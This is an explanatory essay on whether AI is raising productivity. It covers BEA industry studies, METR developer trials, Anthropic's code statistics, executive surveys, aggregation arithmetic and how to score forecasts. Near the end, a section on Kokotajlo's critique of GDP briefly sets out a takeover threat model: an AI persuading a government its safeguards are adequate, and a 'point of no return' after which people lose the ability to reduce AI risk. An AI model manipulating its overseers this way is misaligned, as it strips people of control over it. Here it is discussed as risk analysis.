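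AI use explained little about which industries had driven the national pickup. It accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth, which also depend on industry size, had changed compared with 2010–19. Manufacturing's contribution had increased by more than the information sector's, even though fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

The two results are compatible, because AI may help the industries that use it most without yet making much difference to the national total. But the first result could also arise because software companies and consultancies were already growing faster and were quick to adopt AI. The second comparison partly corrects for this by looking at changes since the 2010s, and the relationship nearly disappears.

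The pickup was also narrow. National productivity growth in the study's data averaged about 2.5 per cent a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2 per cent in 2010–19. The industries with the smallest contributions, which together make up 64 per cent of the economy, contributed nothing on balance. This could reflect a new technology spreading from a few early adopters, but a few industries doing well for unrelated reasons would produce much the same pattern. The period also begins during 2022, so some of the 2.5 per cent may be recovery from that year's fall in productivity.

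### What Highfill and Samuels compared

Highfill and Samuels at BEA used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. They had productivity data for 61 private industries but data on AI use for only 19 broad sectors. They classified an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. Eleven industries met this test, in information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management and education. They compared growth in 1998–2021 with growth in 2022 and 2023.

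AI-intensive industries did better by 2.1 points a year on TFP, a result that was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. For labour productivity the difference was 1.3 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The averages behind these results are more revealing:

| Average growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
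| TFP, other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| **Difference in TFP** | | | **2.15** |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.91% | 2.99% | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24% | 0.02% | −1.22 |
| **Difference in labour productivity** | | | **1.30** |

Labour productivity growth in the AI-intensive industries hardly changed. A slowdown in the other industries accounted for almost all of the 1.3-point difference and about 40 per cent of the difference in TFP.

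That would not matter if both groups would have slowed equally without AI, as the design assumes, but this is hard to accept for 2022 and 2023. Supply problems, reopening and jumps in energy prices probably affected farms, restaurants, airlines and factories more than software publishers and law firms. Any such difference would appear in the results as a benefit of AI.

In an alternative version, Highfill and Samuels changed the year used to classify the industries from 2022 to 2018, but they kept the same comparison before and after 2021 and did not test other starting years. The TFP difference shrank from 2.1 to 0.9 points and the labour productivity difference from 1.3 to 0.6. Neither is statistically significant. The only change in the top group was that finance and insurance replaced education, so the main result depends heavily on one or two sectors. The 0.9-point estimate is very imprecise,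 with a 95 per cent range of roughly −1 to +3 points, so it doesn't contradict the 2.1-point estimate. The reduction in labour input was more robust and appeared in both versions.

The two economists call their results preliminary and say they still need to test some of their choices, including the starting year and the equal weighting of large and small industries. They also could not separate industries that use AI from those that make it. Publishing includes software companies, for example, so an increase in its productivity could come from selling AI products.

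### What data ending in 2023 can say about generative AI

The study provides very little evidence about generative AI. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of 2022, so only one of the two later years could show much of its effect. The 2020–22 survey used to classify industries covered AI in general, including speech recognition, machine vision and sales forecasting. It also counted companies that had only tested the technology.

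Only 3.4 per cent of companies reported using AI in 2018, 5.2 per cent in 2022 and 4.4 per cent in 2023. The fall in 2023 may not be real, since that figure came from a different survey that asked only about the previous two weeks. In 2022 nearly a quarter of companies said they didn't know whether they used AI, so the true share that year could have been much higher.

A rough calculation suggests how much these companies would have had to gain. A sector needed AI use of only about 7 per cent to reach the top quarter. Suppose that in an AI-intensive industry 15 per cent of companies used AI and, because they were larger than average, they produced 30 per cent of its output. To add 2.1 points to the whole industry's TFP growth, these companies would have needed an extra

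2.1 ÷ 0.3 = 7 points a year

for two years running. Gains that large from the AI tools of 2022 are hard to believe. Either far more companies were using AI than said so, or most of the 2.1 points came from something else. The second explanation seems much more likely.

In a follow-up, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that after 2021 prices rose about 2 points a year less in AI-intensive industries than in others. The result held after the switch to the 2018 classification. The two studies use the same industry accounts, and a price index that rises too slowly would produce both results, so the price result is not independent support for the productivity finding. The timing is a problem here too, because the period includes a burst of inflation in which food and energy played a large part. Prices rose by an average of 5.6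 per cent a year in the other industries and 2.3 per cent in the AI-intensive ones. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim in either paper.

The industry production account now includes 2024, which adds a second full year of generative AI. BEA found that TFP grew faster in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries than in the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. But these industries already had faster average TFP growth than the others before 2022, which makes the finding weaker evidence of an AI effect.

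| Contribution to US growth, points a year | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Other capital | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| **Total growth** | **2.28** | **2.68** |

National TFP growth was slightly lower than before. The economy grew faster because people worked more, partly as employment recovered from the pandemic, whereas a labour-saving technology would by itself lead people to work less. Software and research contributed more to growth than before, which could include some early spending on AI. The contribution of computer hardware had fallen by two-thirds, so through 2024 the data-centre boom had not yet appeared where it should be easiest to find in the accounts.

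## Comparing the statistics with workplace reports and experiments

TFP in the US business sector grew by 0.8 per cent in 2025. In early 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked 349 engineers, academics and other technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it let them finish tasks three times as fast. Both figures could be accurate, because the survey covers particular tasks in jobs that suit AI unusually well. Comparing them requires working out how much a gain on one task raises the productivity of a firm, an industry and a country.

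| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whether people find AI useful, and for what | People misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Activity count | How much more code or text people produce | More material may not be more useful |
| Controlled experiment | Whether AI changed speed or quality on the tested tasks | The tasks and volunteers may be unusual |
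| Company accounts | Whether a firm sells more for what it spends | Sales also depend on prices, demand and rivals |
| Industry data | Whether all the firms together produce more per hour | Price errors, noise and other causes |

Experiments provide the best evidence that AI caused a gain, but they cover very little of the economy. Industry data include firms that lost business as well as those that won it, but they rarely show what caused a gain.

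### Why speed can rise more than value

METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people change which tasks they do when some tasks take less time.

Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on experiments, working at the same speed as before. She spends the other 10 using AI to make interactive charts that would take 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 30 + 90 = 120 hours, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts help the project only as much as 30 more hours of experiments would have, her week's work is worth (30 + 30) ÷ 40 = 1.5 times as much as before.

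Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know that people estimate such gains poorly, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR was able to examine published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

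### METR's trials of software developers

METR staff had learned from their own experiment to distrust self-reports. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the software projects they were working on. The developers did 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

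For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results were equivalent to:

- Developers' forecast of the time with AI: 76 minutes
- Their estimate after the study: 80 minutes
- Measured time: 119 minutes

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain. The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI tools, but it remains useful as a test of self-reports, because the developers had done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was under way. The survey respondents were different people answering a different question, so they may have been right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt their estimate.

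In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the newcomers.

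METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

A trial will understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose every task takes 10 hours without AI. With AI, three-quarters of tasks take nine hours and the rest take four, so the average is 7.75 hours, a saving of 22.5 per cent. Without the four-hour tasks, the measured saving would be only 10 per cent.

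An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, finds an overall speed-up of 6 per cent in the raw data and estimates speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent in different settings. One estimate, which adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, is 20 per cent, but its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

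A newer design avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone spent up to eight hours making the same AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group had achieved in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast

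This compares one AI model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But making a script faster suits AI because the result has a clear score, which much office work lacks.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published much larger numbers in its stock market listing documents. It said Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the amended version of 2 November, it also stated that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered the original filing in October, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covered the amended version.

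The 90 per cent figure for code written by AI can't be converted into a productivity gain. Redwood Research points out in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that nobody knows how that share relates to engineers' speed. Suppose an engineer without AI needs an eight-hour day to write and check 100 lines. If AI writes 90 of them in a minute but she spends the rest of the day finding its mistakes and writing the other ten, she has saved no time. If her part takes an hour instead, she is about eight times as fast, but AI's share is still 90 per cent.

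The 45-fold increase doesn't measure output either, because two programs can do the same job in 10 lines or in 30, and deleting code is sometimes an improvement. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, which its *When AI builds itself* called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The rise from 8 to over 45 in one quarter partly reflects a change of baseline from 2021–24 to 2024 alone. Still, it's very hard to believe that engineers became five times as useful in that time.

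Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output. In the simplest version of his model, the gain depends on the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI:

gain in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8

If the new code is 1.83 times as wordy, the true increase in code is only about 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of the model then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Research also needs computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply, so a 2.8-fold gain for researchers might speed up the whole company's research by only about 1.8 times. (Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.)

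For a 45-fold increase in code, the same formula gives an output gain of √45 = 6.7, but this result is much less reliable because it depends more on how well extra code can replace other research work. When Kwa varied that assumption widely, the estimated gain ranged from 2.75 to 2.91 for an eightfold increase and from 3.7 to 12 for a 45-fold increase.

Direct evidence on Anthropic's progress suggests a smaller effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted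 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A proper measure of software productivity would divide the amount of working software that people use, adjusted for quality, by the hours of everyone involved, including the people who review and fix the code. There is no standard unit for that output, so the official accounts value in-house software largely at what it costs to make.

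Epoch AI has tried to measure programming output by how long the work would take a person. It took 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. Under this method, a thousand lines of padded code that do a ten-minute job count as ten minutes of work. But a feature that nobody wants still counts for all the hours it would have taken, and the models' estimates could be wrong.

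### What executives report

Executives see sales and staffing for a whole firm, which an individual engineer usually doesn't. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives the main results:

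| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% (United States 78%, Australia 59%) |
| Executives reporting no effect on labour productivity in the past three years | 89% |
| Average effect on labour productivity in the past three years | +0.29% |
| Expected effect on labour productivity in the next three years | +1.4% |
| Expected effect on employment in the next three years | −0.7% |

If 0.29 per cent is the average over all firms, the 11 per cent that noticed an effect must have gained 0.29 ÷ 0.11 = 2.6 per cent on average. That is far less than the doubling or tripling that technical workers report.

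These are also self-reports, and an executive who answers "no effect" may mean that any effect was too small to notice. If half of the 89 per cent had gained 0.5 per cent without noticing, the true average would be about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.29. The survey is also about a year old, and AI tools have improved a lot since then.

Many firms that use AI don't use it much. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled an executive's speed during that time, the executive would do 41.5 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, a gain of less than 4 per cent.

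The expected gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is a little under half a point a year. As the detection formula showed, an acceleration of that size could take decades to confirm in national data. The national figures could therefore be inconclusive even if the executives are right about their firms. The executives may also be wrong, and their employees already disagree with them about jobs, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

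### From one task to a whole industry

The usual rule for adding up gains on separate tasks is

economy-wide gain ≈ share of costs in the affected tasks × cost saving

It follows from a result economists call Hulten's theorem, and works best for small savings in competitive markets. For a single industry, the calculation uses the share of that industry's costs.

Suppose a typical insurer spends $100 million a year, including $4 million on 40,000 reviews of claim files at $100 each. AI cuts the cost of a review to $50, including the AI subscription. File reviews are 4 per cent of costs, so the gain is

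4% × 50% = 2%

The insurer now provides the same insurance for $98 million. A reviewer can truthfully say that AI has doubled her output, while an economist studying the insurance industry finds a gain of 2 per cent. If the industry's sales equal 5 per cent of GDP, the national gain is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per cent. The same arithmetic explains why the nail gun had a small effect on housebuilding.

The rule estimates the gain in TFP. Output per hour in insurance could rise by more, because wages are only part of the insurer's costs. If wages make up half the costs and account for the whole $2 million saving, hours fall by 4 per cent.

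Both numbers in the rule are easy to exaggerate. The share should include only work that AI has taken over or sped up, which is usually much less than the work it could do. The saving should be what remains after paying for the AI and for the time people spend instructing it and checking its answers.

### What changes the total

If AI speeds up coding but reviewers can't keep up, code waits in a queue and customers get new features no sooner. Richmond (2026), in *Anthropic Technical Expert*, quotes Fiona Fung, who manages Anthropic's Claude Code team, saying "coding is no longer the bottleneck". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI. Individual developers' gains had persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

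The rule already allows for tasks that AI leaves unchanged, because the affected share excludes them. But it still has to subtract the cost of any extra work AI creates for other people. If the insurer's faster reviews contain more errors, and correcting them costs $400,000, the gain falls from 2.0 to 1.6 per cent.

People may not use all the time they save for work. If the reviewers spend a quarter of it on longer breaks, the insurer loses another $500,000 of the gain. The breaks benefit the staff, but productivity figures miss this benefit because output and recorded hours stay the same. If the staff went home early instead and the statistics recorded the shorter hours, the same saving would raise output per hour. People surveyed about how much time AI saves them would give the same answer in all these cases.

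People also spend saved time on work of little value. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have made by hand.

**Competition between firms.** Suppose ten architecture firms share 100 contracts equally, and one of them uses AI to write better bids. It wins 15 contracts, so its sales rise by 50 per cent with the same staff, and it publishes a case study. The other nine firms win 85 contracts instead of 90, and the industry designs no more buildings than before. Once all ten firms use AI, each wins 10 contracts again but now also pays for AI.

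Price competition can have the opposite effect on company accounts. If every insurer passes on its 2 per cent saving through lower premiums, profits don't change and sales per employee may not rise. But customers get the same insurance for less money, and with a good price index, measured productivity would rise. Company accounts can therefore hide AI's effect on an industry when profits are flat, or exaggerate it when one firm's sales rise sharply.

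**Newly possible work.** At $50 a review, the insurer also reviews 20,000 small claims that weren't worth reviewing at $100, so each of these reviews must be worth between $50 and $100. If they are worth $75 on average, their total value exceeds their cost by 20,000 × ($75 − $50) = $500,000, which adds half a percentage point to the gain. With the corrections and the longer breaks also counted, the total gain is 1.6 per cent.

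Some new work was impossible at any price before AI, such as an analysis that no number of reviewers could have finished in time. Such work had no earlier price to limit its value, so the rule could badly underestimate the gain if there is a lot of it. Anyone who argues this should be able to name the new products and who is paying for them.

### When a large gain and a flat statistic can both be right

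Suppose software developers account for 2 per cent of a country's costs, and AI halves the cost of everything they do over three years. National productivity rises by about 1 per cent, or about a third of a percentage point a year. The developers are right that their productivity has doubled, but the change would be very hard to see in national statistics.

There is a limit to how far this explanation stretches. To stand out from normal variation over three years, US productivity growth has to be about 1.4 points a year above its old average, or 4.2 per cent in total. If the people whose time AI frees find other work, a cost saving of 50 per cent would have to reach tasks that make up

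4.2% ÷ 50% = 8.4%

of the country's costs within three years. A few occupations could have spectacular gains without reaching that threshold.

Suppose a consultancy claims that AI has already halved the cost of a fifth of all American work. That implies a productivity gain of 10 per cent, or more than 3 percentage points a year over three years, which should be visible in the productivity figures. Either the consultancy has exaggerated, or most of the extra output is of kinds that the statistics measure poorly, such as free services or software that firms write for themselves. To support the second explanation, the consultancy would need to identify that output and estimate its size.

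The same comparison can be made within a firm. If staff say AI has doubled their output, but the firm finishes no more work, makes no improvements that customers notice and pays for just as many hours, the gain has disappeared before reaching any official statistic, so a better price index would not recover it.

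## Using productivity data to make and score forecasts

A forecast about AI and productivity can concern the economy itself or a published statistic. "AI will raise output per hour by 5 per cent by 2035" compares the real economy with one that never had AI, which nobody will observe. Anyone can check "BLS will report productivity growth of at least 2 per cent a year", but the reported figure will depend on much besides AI.

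### The main forecasts on one scale

Most economists who estimate AI's own effect multiply the share of work affected by the cost saving, as in the insurance example. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that within ten years AI would affect about 4.6 per cent of tasks and save 14.4 per cent of their cost:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is 0.07 points of TFP growth a year. A year earlier, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had multiplied a 30 per cent gain in cognitive work by that work's 60 per cent share of the economy:

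30% × 60% = 18%

The second estimate, 18 per cent, is 27 times Acemoglu's, and the whole difference comes from the inputs. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with the AI tools of 2022 and 2023, so his estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The 18 per cent figure requires AI to help with practically all cognitive work, but around the start of 2026 executives were using it for only 1.5 hours a week.

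*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later estimates, including those by Aghion and Bunel; Filippucci, Gal and Schief; the OECD; and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports one from the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports the TFP assumption of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress. Jason Furman gave his forecast to the journalist 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Goldman Sachs published an early bank estimate in 2023.

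These forecasts use different measures. A TFP gain also encourages investment, and once capital per hour has caught up with output per hour,

extra labour productivity growth = extra TFP growth ÷ labour's share of cost

With a labour share of two-thirds, that means multiplying TFP estimates by 1.5. GDP estimates need no conversion if AI leaves total hours unchanged.

| Forecast | Published estimate | Main inputs | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
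|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP up 0.66% over ten years | Tasks affected, cost savings | 0.1 |
| CBO, 2026 | TFP growth up 0.1 points a year, 2026–36 | AI investment and wider use | 0.15 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | Tasks affected, adoption, cost savings | 0.15 |
| EY-Parthenon, 2026 | Labour productivity up 1.5–3% over ten years | Gains by industry | 0.15–0.3 |
| Filippucci and co-authors, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.25–0.6 points a year | Each sector's exposure to AI | 0.4–0.9 |
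| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points a year for ten years | Same approach, countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP up 7% over ten years | Tasks AI could automate | 0.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.5–1.3 points a year | Tasks GPT-4 could do, adoption | 0.8–2.0 |
| Furman, 2026 | Labour productivity growth up from 1.5% to about 2.5% | His judgement | 1.0 |
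| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | Productivity up 18% over ten years | Gain in cognitive work | 1.7 |

The conversion probably gives too large a figure over a single decade, because investment takes time to catch up. *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that the CBO expects AI to raise output by 1 per cent by 2036. Adding 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth for ten years would account for all of that, leaving almost nothing for extra capital to contribute.

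A ten-year average also hides the timing of productivity gains. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. If it had raised output per hour by 5 per cent over ten years, annual growth would have been half a percentage point higher for that decade and then returned to normal. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because factories reorganised around it, and the microscope made research more productive. The paper finds that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that such technologies have historically spread slowly. Someone who agrees could reasonably forecast a small gain by 2030 and a large one by 2050.

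### Forecasts of the published total

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected GDP growth of 2.5 per cent a year and TFP growth of 1.2 per cent over 2025–29. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, those forecasts rose to 3.3 and 2.0 per cent.

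The economists' forecast of 1.2 per cent includes every influence on TFP, so the AI effect it implies depends on the baseline. TFP grew by about 1.0 per cent a year over the previous five years, which leaves 0.2 points for AI and any other change. CBO's forecast for 2025–29 is 0.8 per cent, of which roughly 0.1 points come from AI. The economists' forecast was almost half a point higher than CBO's forecast without AI.

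They gave the rapid scenario a probability of only 14 per cent, which looks low after the progress of 2026. But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement about AI's abilities did, so better AI models alone won't resolve these differences.

Professional forecasters have a poor record of predicting productivity growth from earlier technology. In the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, respondents predict average labour productivity growth over the next ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* reports that the median forecast was 1.5 per cent from 1992 to 1998, while actual growth over the following decade was 2.1 to 2.7 per cent. By 2004 the median forecast had risen to 2.5 per cent, just before growth fell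 to 1.3 per cent. The median forecast was down to 1.3 per cent in 2023 and reached 1.8 per cent in early 2026.

Forecasters seem to have followed recent data, but the data in the 1990s were also wrong. In early 1997, BLS figures put productivity growth over the previous ten years at 0.7 per cent a year, so a forecast of 1.5 per cent was optimistic at the time.

### How a correct forecaster can look wrong

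Leaving out random variation, published growth is roughly

baseline + true AI effect − the part that statistics miss + other causes

The table shows two possible economies, with growth in per cent a year.

| | Large AI effect, mostly missed | Small AI effect, other causes strong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True AI effect | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Missed by the statistics | −0.7 | 0 |
| Other causes | 0 | +0.8 |
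| **Published growth** | **1.8** | **2.5** |

A forecaster who expects AI to add one percentage point to growth will predict growth of 2.5 per cent. Her prediction will be wrong in the first economy, where AI does add one point, and exactly right in the second, where it does not.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, believes that the recent US productivity pickup happened because firms kept spare workers during the pandemic and later let staffing return to normal, rather than because of AI. 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his study, reports that labour productivity growth rose from 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 per cent after 2022. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew by 2.5 per cent, but utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07 per cent. In a comparison of industries,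 this labour hoarding helped to explain productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI use or exposure had a statistically significant effect.

That is fairly good evidence that the statistics have not yet recorded a large AI effect. It can't rule out a large effect that the statistics miss, and with so few years of data, a real but modest effect could easily fail a significance test.

The same summary warns that US federal borrowing could be $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the pickup fades, and criticises CBO for counting on AI. By its own rule, each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes borrowing by about $300 billion, so $2.2 trillion corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.7 points. CBO attributes only 0.1 points to AI, so if AI contributed nothing and everything else went as expected, the extra borrowing would be closer to $300 billion.

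CBO's growth forecast will also be a weak test of its AI assumption. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent. That range is 34 times as wide as the assumed AI effect. A fair way to score such ranges is to check over many years whether about two-thirds of outcomes fall inside them. CBO also bases its forecasts on current law, so a new tax or tariff could cause a forecast error unrelated to its economics.

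### Rewriting a bad question

The answer to the precise-sounding question "Will US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 exceed 4 per cent?" changed when BLS revised its estimate in December. The answer also depends on what "productivity growth" means. The BLS release with the revision also includes a figure for manufacturing.

| Reading of the question | Growth | Above 4%? |
|---|---|---|
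| Nonfarm business, annualised rate, first estimate | 3.6% | No |
| Nonfarm business, annualised rate, revised estimate | 4.9% | Yes |
| Nonfarm business, growth within the quarter, revised | 1.2% | No |
| Nonfarm business, over four quarters, revised | 2.4% | No |
| Manufacturing, annualised rate, revised | −0.5% | No |

The revision can reverse a ranking of forecasters. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means yes, 0 means no and lower scores are better. If Ana gave "above 4 per cent" a probability of 20 per cent and Ben gave it 60, their scores would be:

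- First estimate: Ana 0.2² = 0.04, Ben 0.6² = 0.36
- Revised estimate: Ana 0.8² = 0.64, Ben 0.4² = 0.16

Asking forecasters for a number makes their scores less sensitive to data revisions. A forecast of 4.2 per cent would have missed the first estimate by 0.6 percentage points and the revised one by 0.7.

A better version of the question would specify:

- **Series:** BLS labour productivity, nonfarm business sector.
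- **Period:** percentage growth from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.
- **Vintage:** the second estimate in BLS's *Productivity and Costs*, ignoring later revisions.
- **Baseline:** 1.5 per cent a year, the average from late 2007 to late 2019.
- **Answer:** a median and a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80 per cent chance of containing the result.
- **Fallback:** if BLS delays the release, use the first one that contains the figure.

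The figure is 2.4 per cent, which is 0.9 points above the baseline but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947. Forecasters should therefore choose a baseline before they see the result.

Later vintages are usually more accurate, but none is final. Kishor reports that BLS first estimated productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 per cent and had revised it to 2.7 per cent by 2008. In the current annual index, the figure is 2.1 per cent, though that series may not cover exactly the same businesses. The answer to a question about whether growth had exceeded 2.5 per cent would have changed from no to yes and back to no. A sensible compromise is to score a forecast on an early vintage, so that people learn from it, and again five years later on the vintage then available.

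Even the improved question isn't about AI. A longer period would help, such as average growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, with a matching question about utilisation-adjusted TFP. Asking for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, as Karger and colleagues did, shows how much difference each person expects AI to make. But only one scenario can happen, so nobody can score that expected difference.

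### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Forecasters of AI's wider consequences have often defined its milestones by economic growth. One definition of transformative AI is software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling AI's rise slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

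Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to using GDP this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that:

1. The date that matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.
2. Advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but not necessarily the same advances.
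3. The delays may also differ. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, while gaining political influence could be much quicker.
4. The point of no return could therefore come years before growth speeds up, or years after.

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is far too expensive to replace office workers, but it can persuade a government that its safeguards are good enough. He also notes that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, though world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

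The two dates could be years apart even if statisticians measured every chatbot and data centre perfectly. Missed output and publication delays would make GDP an even later signal, and regulation could too. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that very capable AI may leave GDP little changed if governments restrict its use in housing or medicine.

The best reasons to keep using GDP are that it covers the whole economy, has a long history and follows published rules that an AI company can't rewrite. A large, lasting rise in GDP means that the economy is producing much more, whereas an impressive demonstration may never become a useful product. GDP is also close to what people want to forecast when they ask about incomes or tax revenue.

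Defenders of GDP as a warning sign can also argue that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth might require automating, say, 30 per cent of human tasks, by which time AI might also be able to cause a point of no return. That seems plausible for the explosive growth in these definitions, but a noticeable pickup needs much less. By the earlier calculation, it would be enough to halve, within three years, the cost of tasks that make up 8.4 per cent of the country's costs, provided the statistics recorded the gain. If AI spreads through ordinary business first, GDP should give some warning.

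Kokotajlo seems right to me that GDP growth is a poor guide to when dangerous AI abilities arrive, because growth can be normal both when AI is weak and when it is powerful but few firms use it. He later agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still applied.

### Earlier signals and how they fail

Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI projects was a better measure than GDP. Share prices respond immediately, but they reflect expected profits, interest rates and investors' mood as well as technology. On 23 July 2026, the seven biggest US technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value, according to 冯, even though their AI models had not become worse.

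Faster expected growth should also raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Kishor found that professional forecasters' implied real rate rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 per cent as their productivity forecasts rose. Before 2010, however, their productivity and interest-rate forecasts tended to move in opposite directions. CBO expects high interest rates partly because of rising government debt, so a rise in rates isn't clear evidence of an AI boom.

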